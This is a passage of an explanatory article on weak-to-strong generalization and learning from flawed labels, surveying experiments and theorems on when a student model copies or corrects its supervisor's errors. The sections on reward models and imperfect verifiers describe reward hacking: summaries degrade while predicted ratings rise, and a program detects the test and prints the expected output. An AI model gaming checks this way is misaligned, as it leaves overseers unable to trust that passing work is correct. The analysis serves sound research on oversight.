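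On the language tasks, stopping training when the student was most accurate, judged by correct labels, recovered 10 percentage points more of the gap than stopping when it best matched the weak labels, and 15 points more than training to the end. When the supervisor was much weaker than the student, accuracy often began to fall before the student had seen all the data once. The student had not yet repeated any examples, so it was learning a pattern in the errors that carried over to new examples rather than memorizing particular ones.

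Other remedies for random noise gave similarly weak results. A loss function designed to resist label noise was no better than the usual one. Low-rank adaptation, which trains only a small set of additional weights, did not help either, although methods of this type seem to help language models withstand random label noise. Keeping only the supervisor's most confident labels helped when the labels were about 60% accurate, but not when they were 70–80% accurate. Burns and colleagues did not fully tune each method, so better versions might still work.

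The confidence term did help. It replaces each training label with a weighted average of the weak label and the student's current answer. For the largest students, the weight on the student's answer rises from 0 to 0.75 during the first fifth of training. Suppose the supervisor gives "correct" a probability of 0.7 and the student leans towards "incorrect". At that final weight, the student's new target for "correct" is 0.25 × 0.7, or about 0.18.

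The method adds assumptions that do not come from the labels. One is that the student's view is better than the supervisor's when they disagree. Another is that half the answers in each batch are correct, because the method sets its cut-off to count exactly that many as "correct". This suited these tasks because the researchers had balanced them. The first assumption is much less safe when the student is only a little stronger than its supervisor. Burns and colleagues found that the method slightly reduced performance for smaller students, and EleutherAI saw little effect when a model with half a billion weights supervised one with 8 billion.

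### An argument about human feedback

Doomimir never answered the question, but commenters on *And All the Shoggoths Merely Players* argued about what these experiments imply for Yudkowsky's claim that learning from human raters' feedback is dangerous because their errors are predictable.

One commenter treated both sets of results as evidence against him. Networks can learn from labels that are mostly wrong, even when the wrong labels tend to be classes easily confused with the right one, and stronger students do better than weaker ones with labels from the same weak supervisor. If learning from flawed labels obviously led to disaster, we would expect these experiments to show some sign of it.

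Another commenter replied that Rolnick and colleagues had always kept the right label at least as common as any wrong one, while the worry about human feedback is about cases where people's most likely label is wrong. Accuracy collapsed when a wrong label became as common as the right one, so the commenter thought the experiment supported Yudkowsky if anything, but didn't think it had much bearing either way.

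The first commenter was not persuaded, because "calls a 1 a 7 a fifth of the time" is also a short description of a regular error. If regular errors were the problem, the network should have become steadily worse as they became more common, but it barely changed until the tie. The reply was that the network probably does learn this error. When shown a 1, it gives "7" a probability of about 20%, but it answers "1" because that label is still more likely. The error would appear in its answers if it chose them at random in proportion to their probabilities.

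The reply fits the arithmetic, since accuracy should be about 50% at a tie and nearly full when a label falls just short of one.

According to a further comment, the right label's lead over the wrong ones does not fully explain accuracy. Accuracy on ImageNet fell steadily as random labels were added, even though the right label remained much more common than any wrong one. The likely reason is limited data, since Rolnick and colleagues found that accuracy stopped falling when they simulated an infinitely large batch.

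The commenters also disagreed about the weak-to-strong results. The one who defended Yudkowsky made a rough estimate from the graphs for the language tasks, where every question has two possible answers:

- The supervisor is right about 60% of the time. The student disagrees with it on a tenth of those questions, and so is wrong on 6% of all questions.
- The supervisor is wrong about 40% of the time. The student agrees with it on 70% of those questions, and so is wrong on another 28%.

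The student is therefore wrong on 34% of questions, and on this account 28 of those 34 percentage points are errors it copied from its supervisor. Learning the supervisor's errors would then already be the main limit on the student's accuracy.

Two models can make the same mistake without one copying the other, because some questions are hard for both. Models of similar size also make very similar predictions, even when both learn from correct labels. To find out how much the student copied from its supervisor, one would need to know how often a strong model trained on correct labels makes the same mistakes as that supervisor.

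Knowing the ceiling accuracy narrows the range. Suppose a strong model trained on correct labels would be wrong on 20% of questions. If its errors were independent of the supervisor's, 8 of those 20 points would fall on questions the supervisor also gets wrong, and weak supervision would account for the other 20 of the student's 28. If all its errors fell on those questions, weak supervision would account for only 8. Both figures are well below 28 but not negligible. The commenter who raised the objection thought the experiments with easily predicted errors were a better reason for concern than this estimate.

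Another participant argued that stopping training early enough should usually keep a stronger student from doing worse than a weaker one, though its performance would level off because training would have to end sooner. This depends on whether the student learns the task faster than it learns the errors, and on finding the right time to stop. The participant suggested choosing that time by studying similar tasks with reliable labels, which again uses information from outside the supervisor's labels.

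### Reward models

A *reward model* predicts which of two chatbot answers a person would prefer, and developers use its scores to train the chatbot. Predicting these preferences was the hardest task for Burns and colleagues' students. Ordinary training usually recovered about 10% of the gap and almost never more than 20%. Stopping training when the student best matched the real preferences added about 5 percentage points. Stopping this way after first training the student on the text of the conversations brought the total to 30–40%.

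The "correct" labels in this experiment were human preferences, and the errors were a small model's failures to predict them, so these figures do not measure how well a student overcomes human errors. If raters favoured confident answers whether or not they were true, a student that learned this bias would count as more accurate.

Burns and colleagues also stopped before the step in which a chatbot is trained using the reward model. That step matters because the chatbot then determines which answers the reward model scores. Stiennon and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, varied how far training for higher predicted ratings could move a model from its starting behaviour. As the model moved further, people liked its summaries more at first and then less, while the predicted ratings kept rising. Some of the summaries produced furthest from the starting behaviour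 contained tripled question marks and the phrase "pls halp".

### Imperfect verifiers

For mathematics and programming, developers often replace the human rater with a *verifier*, a program that checks the answer and gives a reward of 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails. If the verifier makes random errors at rate η, a model's average reward is

$$\eta+(1-2\eta)\times\text{the model's accuracy}$$

This is the ranking formula with reward in place of disagreement. As long as η is below one half, the more accurate model gets the higher average reward.

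A verifier with a loophole behaves differently. Suppose that before training, 50% of a model's answers are right and 49% are ordinary wrong ones, and the verifier misjudges a fifth of each kind at random. The remaining 1% are wrong answers that always pass, such as a program that detects the test and prints the expected output. A common form of training rewards the model but penalizes it for moving away from its starting behaviour. At the optimum, each answer's probability is its starting probability multiplied by e^(sr), where r is the answer's average reward and s is the strength of the training, rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1.

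| Strength s | Accuracy without the loophole | Accuracy with it | Share of loophole answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 1% |
| 5 | 95% | 91% | 5% |
| 10 | 99.8% | 87% | 13% |
| 20 | over 99.9% | 48% | 52% |
| 40 | over 99.9% | 2% | 98% |

At the start, the verifier is wrong about 21% of the time, and the loophole accounts for one percentage point of that. At a strength of 40, it is wrong on 99% of the model's answers. The verifier has not changed, but the model now mostly gives answers that the verifier misjudges. In supervised learning, by contrast, the student does not influence which inputs its supervisor labels.

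The random errors make the loophole worse. Right answers receive an average reward of only 0.8 because the verifier rejects a fifth of them, while loophole answers receive 1. If the verifier accepted every right answer, both would receive 1, and the loophole's share could never exceed 2%, however strong the training. Random errors that would be harmless alone can therefore give a systematic error an advantage.

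## The same assumption in theorems on weak-to-strong learning

Burns and colleagues' students often outperformed supervisors whose errors were far from random, so the theory of random flips cannot explain their success. Since 2024, theorists have proved that a student can outperform even a supervisor that always gives the same input the same label. Each proof assumes that the student will not learn some of the supervisor's errors. It must also assume that most of what the student fails to learn from the supervisor is error rather than truth.

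### Errors outside the student's class

Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, study labels that are real numbers, such as house prices. They measure the gap between two rules by the average squared difference between their predictions. The student picks the rule in its class that is closest to the supervisor's, and they call the remaining gap the *misfit*. It corresponds to the disagreement rate for yes-or-no labels. If the class is convex and contains the true rule, then

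$$\text{student's error}\;\le\;\text{supervisor's error}-\text{misfit}$$

The worse the student fits its labels, the more it must have improved on them.

The proof is easiest for a linear class, in which adding two rules or multiplying a rule by a number always gives another rule in the class. Picture each rule as a point in space and the class as a flat plane, with squared distance standing for the average squared difference. The true rule lies on the plane, and the supervisor's rule floats somewhere above it. The student's rule is the point on the plane nearest the supervisor's, which is directly below it. The truth, the student and the supervisor therefore form a triangle with a right angle at the student, and by Pythagoras' theorem

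$$\text{supervisor's error}=\text{misfit}+\text{student's error}$$

If the class is convex but not flat, the angle at the student is at least a right angle, so the gain is at least the misfit.

For example, suppose the prices of houses on a street depend only on floor area, and both sides of the street have the same number and mix of houses. An appraiser overvalues every house on the north side by $30,000 and undervalues every house on the south side by $10,000. In units of $10,000, the squared errors are 9 and 1, which average 5. The student fits a straight line to the appraiser's values as a function of floor area. The line cannot represent the difference between the two sides, so it averages the appraiser's errors and values every house $10,000 too high. The student's predictions differ from the appraiser's by $20,000 on every house, so the misfit is 4, and the student's squared error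 is 1.

The student reproduced the appraiser's constant overvaluation, which a straight line can represent, but not the part of the error that depends on the side of the street. A student that also had each house's side of the street as an input would have copied the appraiser exactly, with a misfit of zero and an error of 5.

Now suppose that the valuations are the same, but houses on the north side really are worth $40,000 more than equally large ones on the south side. The appraiser then values every house $10,000 too high, for an error of 1. The student learns the same line as before and has the same misfit of 4, but its error is 5. The misfit is now the amount by which the student's error exceeds the appraiser's, because the student's line leaves out a real difference in value between the two sides.

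Charikar and colleagues saw this reversal in experiments with artificial tasks. When an eight-layer network learned from a two-layer one, it improved on its teacher by almost exactly the misfit. When they swapped the two networks, the student did worse than its teacher by almost exactly the misfit. The eight-layer student also did worse than its two-layer teacher, by about the misfit, when both networks had little data for learning their representations, because the eight-layer network then learned the worse representation.

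Their assumptions hold only approximately on real data. In one of their tasks, predicting how readily molecules dissolve in fat, the supervisor's error minus the misfit was 0.90 for the best student, but that student's actual error was 1.07. A second version of the theorem allows for this by adding terms for a truth that lies slightly outside the class and for a limited number of labels.

The class also has to be convex. The class of thresholds is not convex, which is why a threshold student could be wrong on 30% of inputs when its supervisor was wrong on only 20%.

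### Mistakes that cost correct answers elsewhere

Lang and colleagues prove a result for classification. They argue that the usual noise models do not suit a supervisor that is itself a model or a fixed rule, because nothing random corrupts its labels. Their theorem relies instead on similarities between inputs:

- The *neighbourhood* of an input is a set of similar inputs, such as all the fluent paraphrases of a film review.
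- A student is *robust* at an input if it gives that input and all its neighbours the same answer.
- The inputs have *expansion* c if the neighbours of any large enough set of correctly labelled inputs make up more than c times as large a share of the mislabelled ones. This has to hold only for sets on which some rule in the student's class is robust and correct.

Suppose reviews come in groups of five paraphrases, and the supervisor mislabels one review in every group. A robust student must give all five the same answer. If it gives all five the wrong answer, it matches one label and contradicts four, so it fits the labels best by answering all five correctly. Here the expansion can be as close to 1 as we like.

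Another supervisor mislabels all five reviews in a fifth of the groups and none in the others. It is also 80% accurate, but no mislabelled review has a correctly labelled neighbour. The expansion is therefore zero, and a robust student can match every label, including the wrong ones.

The theorem applies separately to the inputs with each correct answer. Let α be the share of those inputs that the supervisor mislabels, which must be below one half, and let r be the share at which the student is not robust. If the student fits its labels reasonably well, then

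$$\text{true error}\;\le\;\text{disagreement rate}+\alpha\left(1-\tfrac{3}{2}c\right)+\frac{2\alpha}{1-2\alpha}\,r$$

With no expansion and a fully robust student, the right-hand side is the disagreement rate plus α. Any student satisfies this bound, so it doesn't guarantee an improvement on the supervisor. Expansion lowers the bound. If the class contains the truth, the best-fitting student contradicts at most a share α of the labels, so if that student is fully robust, its error is at most α(2 − 1.5c). This guarantees an improvement when c is above two thirds. In the first example, with α = 0.2 and c close to 1, the bound is about 10%, although the student's actual error is zero.

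Lang and colleagues tested the condition on film reviews. Their supervisor labelled a review positive if "incredible" appeared more often than "horrible", negative if "horrible" appeared more often, and otherwise gave no label. The student was a linear classifier that used a pretrained language model's representation of each review. The table shows a tighter version of the bound, with the worst result from five training runs:

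| Correct answer | Measured expansion | Supervisor's error | Disagreement rate | Bound on student's error | Student's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | 0.85 | 11% | 12% | 5% | 4% |
| Positive | 0.50 | 33% | 29% | 37% | 35% |

The student corrected most of the supervisor's mistakes on negative reviews, where expansion was high. On positive reviews it did slightly worse than the supervisor. The researchers could only use a heuristic to search for the worst-expanding sets, so the true expansion may be lower than they measured.

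A student that saw only word counts could have put all its weight on "incredible" and "horrible" and reproduced every one of the supervisor's labels. The pretrained representation made that difficult because it places reviews with similar meanings close together. The student's gain therefore depended on the assumption that paraphrases have the same sentiment. Nobody could have measured the expansion from the supervisor's labels alone, because it depends on which reviews the supervisor got wrong.

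### Errors that are slow to learn

A student can also gain when its class contains the supervisor's rule. Medvedev, Lyu and colleagues (2025) study two-layer networks in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Even in Random Feature Networks, Provably*. The first layer computes fixed random features of the input, and training adjusts only how the network combines them. The supervisor trains on unlimited correct labels, so all its errors come from having too few features. The student has far more features and trains on unlimited labels from the supervisor. With enough training, it would copy the supervisor exactly.

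Gradient descent learns some components of a rule faster than others. If λ is a component's learning speed, then after training for a time t the student has learned a share

$$1-e^{-\lambda t}$$

of the supervisor's version of it. At t = 5, the student has learned 99% of a component with λ = 1 but only 5% of one with λ = 0.01. If it continues to t = 500, it has learned 99% of the slow component too.

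The theorem assumes that the truth consists entirely of fast components. The supervisor has only a few features, each of which mixes fast and slow components, so it cannot approximate the truth without adding some slow components. A student that stops training at the right time keeps most of the truth and discards most of these additions. Early stopping therefore prevents the student from learning a pattern of errors that would carry over to new inputs, whereas with random flips it prevented a network from memorizing individual wrong labels.

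The improvement has a limit. Medvedev and colleagues scale errors so that always predicting zero has an error of 1. They prove that if the supervisor's error is L, the student's error is at least

$$\frac{\left(\sqrt{1+3L}-\sqrt{1-L}\right)^2}{4}\;\ge\;\frac{3}{4}L^2$$

whatever the stopping time. If the student could have learned the truth perfectly from correct labels, this also limits the performance gap recovered:

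| Supervisor's error | Lowest possible student error | Highest possible PGR |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.65 | 0.28 |
| 0.5 | 0.19 | 0.62 |
| 0.1 | 0.009 | 0.91 |
| 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.99 |

A supervisor that is barely better than useless therefore produces a student that is not much better. Random flips impose no such limit, because they cancel as labels accumulate. This supervisor's mistakes are the same every time, so they don't cancel even though the student has unlimited labels. Even in a chain of students, each learning from the last, no student's error can fall below L²/4.

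The proof covers only random-feature networks, so the same limit may not hold for large language models. Oliveira and Paquette (2026), in *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*, find that for some simple targets the student's error does shrink in proportion to the square of the supervisor's. Their result relies on an approximation that closely matched their simulations. They also show that when the student learns some components of the truth quickly and others slowly, stopping early can miss the slow components, while continuing can make the student learn the supervisor's errors. There may be no single stopping time that avoids both problems.

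### When student and supervisor are alike

Zeinalpour and Najafi's student uses the same hypothesis class and training rule as its supervisor and doesn't stop training early, so it seems to have no advantage.

Both models predict a number by multiplying each of p input features by a coefficient and adding the results. The supervisor learns from fewer noisy labels than it has coefficients, so many sets of coefficients fit the labels perfectly. Its training rule picks the set with the smallest sum of squares. The student then applies the same rule to m new inputs labelled by the supervisor.

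If m is at least p, the labels determine every coefficient and the student copies its supervisor exactly. If m is smaller, the student can learn only combinations of the m inputs it has seen. On average, it keeps more of the supervisor's rule in directions where the inputs vary more, and the shares it keeps across all p directions add up to m. A shortage of labels therefore in effect restricts the student's class, even though that class is officially the same as the supervisor's.

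Discarding the low-variance directions helps only if they contain mostly error. Suppose, to simplify, that a rule has two independent components, with sizes 10 and 3 in the supervisor's version. The student keeps 90% of the first and 20% of the second, so its components have sizes 9 and 0.6.

- If the true sizes are 10 and 0, the supervisor's squared error is 9 and the student's is 1² + 0.6², or about 1.4.
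- If the true sizes are 10 and 6, the supervisor's squared error is again 9, but the student's is 1² + 5.4², or about 30.

The supervisor's labels are the same in both cases. Zeinalpour and Najafi's theorem favours the first because it assumes that the true coefficients are, on average, equally large in every direction. The true coefficients then have little effect on predictions in directions where the inputs hardly vary, and the supervisor's noise can easily outweigh that effect.

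Their result also requires some directions to vary more than others. If all vary equally, they say, the student cannot gain. More precisely, its expected error is then a weighted average,

$$\frac{m}{p}\times\text{supervisor's error}+\left(1-\frac{m}{p}\right)\times\text{error of always predicting zero}$$

so it could gain only on a supervisor that was worse than predicting zero every time.

In the limit of many features, the student gains at any fixed ratio m/p below 1 if the variances fall off gradually enough. If they fall off more steeply, m/p must also exceed a critical value. The gain always disappears once m reaches p. The researchers cite a large 2025 study by Busbridge and colleagues in which language models likewise stopped outperforming their supervisors when given too many of the supervisors' labels.

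*On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Moniri and Hassani, 2025) traces the student's advantage to *ridge regression*, which penalizes large coefficients. With equal variance in every direction, the student can improve on its supervisor only if the supervisor's penalty was too small. The best penalty depends on how noisy the supervisor's own training labels were, so the student gains by correcting the supervisor's poor assumption about that noise. A student can beat even a supervisor with the best penalty if it uses a different penalty for each direction and these penalties suit the truth better.

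### Errors that every supervisor shares

In these theorems, the assumptions about the truth determine whether a misfit is a gain or a loss. Li and Cai show that without such assumptions, we cannot separate the truth from the supervisor's error using the labels alone, because adding a function to the truth and subtracting it from the error leaves the labels unchanged. With several supervisors, the labels also stay the same if we subtract that function from every supervisor's error. We can therefore learn how the supervisors' errors differ by comparing their labels, but we cannot detect an error they all share.

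In their two worlds with identical labels, each input consists of three independent coin tosses, u, z and v, each worth 1 or −1. One supervisor labels by 2u + z + v and the other by −2u + z − v. The student is a linear rule that can use u and z but not v, so it learns 2u + z from the first supervisor and −2u + z from the second. The truth is u/2 + v in one world and −u/2 − v in the other.

| Mean squared error | Truth is u/2 + v | Truth is −u/2 − v |
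|---|---|---|
| First supervisor | 3.25 | 11.25 |
| Student of the first supervisor | 4.25 | 8.25 |
| Second supervisor | 11.25 | 3.25 |
| Student of the second supervisor | 8.25 | 4.25 |

The first supervisor's student ignores v. It does worse for this if the truth is u/2 + v, because the supervisor is right about v, but better if the truth is the opposite, because the supervisor then has v backwards.

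Without correct labels, any procedure for telling whether the first student improved on its supervisor does no better than a coin toss in the worse of the two cases. The best mixture of supervisors for a student to learn from puts a weight of 5/8 on the first supervisor in one case and 3/8 in the other. Equal weights are the safest choice, with an error 0.25 above the lowest possible in both cases.

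### What agreement between supervisors can reveal

Some methods estimate each supervisor's accuracy without correct labels. The best known, from Dawid and Skene (1979), assumes that the supervisors' errors are independent conditional on the correct answer.

The simplest version has three supervisors answering yes-or-no questions, each equally accurate on both answers. Let b be twice a supervisor's accuracy minus 1, so that it is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfection. If two supervisors err independently, then

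$$2\times\text{agreement rate}-1=b_1b_2$$

Suppose the first and second supervisors agree on 74% of questions, the first and third on 66%, and the second and third on 62%. The three products are then 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. Multiplying the first two and dividing by the third gives b₁² = 0.64, so the first supervisor's accuracy is 90%. The same calculation gives 80% and 70% for the others. (As with repeated labels, the rates would look the same if every supervisor were wrong as often as these are right.)

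Now suppose that all three supervisors follow the same flawed rule, which is wrong on 20% of questions, and each independently departs from it 10% of the time. Every pair agrees on 82% of questions, so the method estimates that each supervisor is 90% accurate. Their real accuracy is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1, or 74%. The 90% is how often each supervisor follows the shared rule, and the agreement rates would be the same if that rule were always right.

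Li and Cai adapt the independence assumption to the student by assuming that each supervisor's errors are unrelated to what the student would learn from any of the others. With at least three supervisors, this determines the best weights except for one number, which no amount of unlabelled data can supply. The assumption still does not establish whether the student has improved on its supervisors, and unlabelled data cannot confirm that the assumption holds.

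### What clean labels add

A few labels known to be correct can supply the missing information. Li and Cai show that a student's gain over its supervisor equals

$$\text{average of }g^2-\text{average of }s^2-2\times\text{average of }f\,(g-s)$$

where g is the supervisor's label, s the student's prediction and f the truth. Anyone with the supervisor and the student can calculate the first two averages. Only the last one depends on the truth, and clean labels can be used to estimate it.

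For the first supervisor in the coin-toss example, g − s is v and the gain is 6 − 5 − 2 × (the average of f × v). The value of f × v is always 0.5 or 1.5 if the truth is u/2 + v, and always −0.5 or −1.5 if the truth is the opposite, so one noiseless clean label is enough to tell the two cases apart.

Problems with more than two candidate truths need more clean labels, but often far fewer than learning the whole rule would take. To choose good weights for m supervisors, a developer must estimate at most m − 1 such averages, however complicated the student is. With five supervisors, 400 clean labels are enough to bring the student's expected error within 0.01 of the best mixture's, if the average squared label is at most 1 at every input. Li and Cai prove this only for squared error and a fixed linear learning method, and all their experiments use synthetic data.

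The weak labels help because they leave less for the clean labels to determine. They stop helping when clean labels are plentiful, because even the best mixture of supervisors can have errors that better weights won't remove.

Clean labels on randomly chosen inputs can also miss a rare error. The shifted supervisor is wrong on a fifth of inputs, so 20 such labels would expose it about 99% of the time. But if all the supervisors shared a mistake that affected only 1% of inputs, 100 clean labels would miss it 37% of the time.

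### A textbook full of typos

Abram Demski's 2025 forum post compares a weak supervisor to a textbook full of typos. The analogy captures the idea behind these theorems. Demski then asks what happens as the student becomes stronger.

He first points out that copying a weak model is harder than it seems. Suppose the supervisor has two hypotheses, that a coin always lands heads or that it always lands tails, and assigns each a probability of one half. If it generates each label separately, the labels look like tosses of a fair coin. A student that has only the same two hypotheses can't reproduce them. He compares this to video games, where a computer has to be much more powerful than an old console to imitate it faithfully.

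But a strong enough student with enough labels should eventually learn to mimic the supervisor. Demski notes that human students often learn to say what the teacher wants to hear, even when they aren't vastly more capable than the teacher. He also expects mimicry to be easier if the student's earlier training included a lot of the supervisor's output. Burns and colleagues' larger students copied fewer errors, but that trend may not hold for much stronger students or for human supervisors.

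Demski proposes giving each label less weight. A standard Bayesian learner treats an observation as certain. With *virtual evidence*, it could instead double the odds of whatever the label claims, which leaves it open to the label being wrong. This alone would only delay mimicry, because enough weak evidence adds up to strong evidence. He therefore suggests making each new label count for less than the one before, so that the labels' total influence stays below a fixed limit however many there are.

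The earlier description-length calculation shows how such a limit could work. At η = 0.2, a 200-bit rule that predicts the supervisor's errors becomes worth learning after 277 labels. If the total weight of the labels is capped at the equivalent of 250 full labels, the rule never becomes worth learning.

The limit also restricts how much the student can learn about the truth. The true rule saves about 0.28 bits per label compared with guessing, which takes one bit per label. If the true rule takes 50 bits to describe, it is worth learning after about 180 labels, so any limit between 180 and 277 lets the student learn it without the errors. If it takes 100 bits, the student needs about 360 labels' worth of evidence, and no limit lets it learn the rule without also learning the errors.

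Demski says he has not worked out how to measure a label's influence, and his proposal offers no extra hope of superhuman performance or of generalizing to unfamiliar situations. He says the limit represents how much evidence we think the supervisor provides. Whoever sets the limit has to judge how reliable the supervisor is, and cannot do so from the supervisor's labels.
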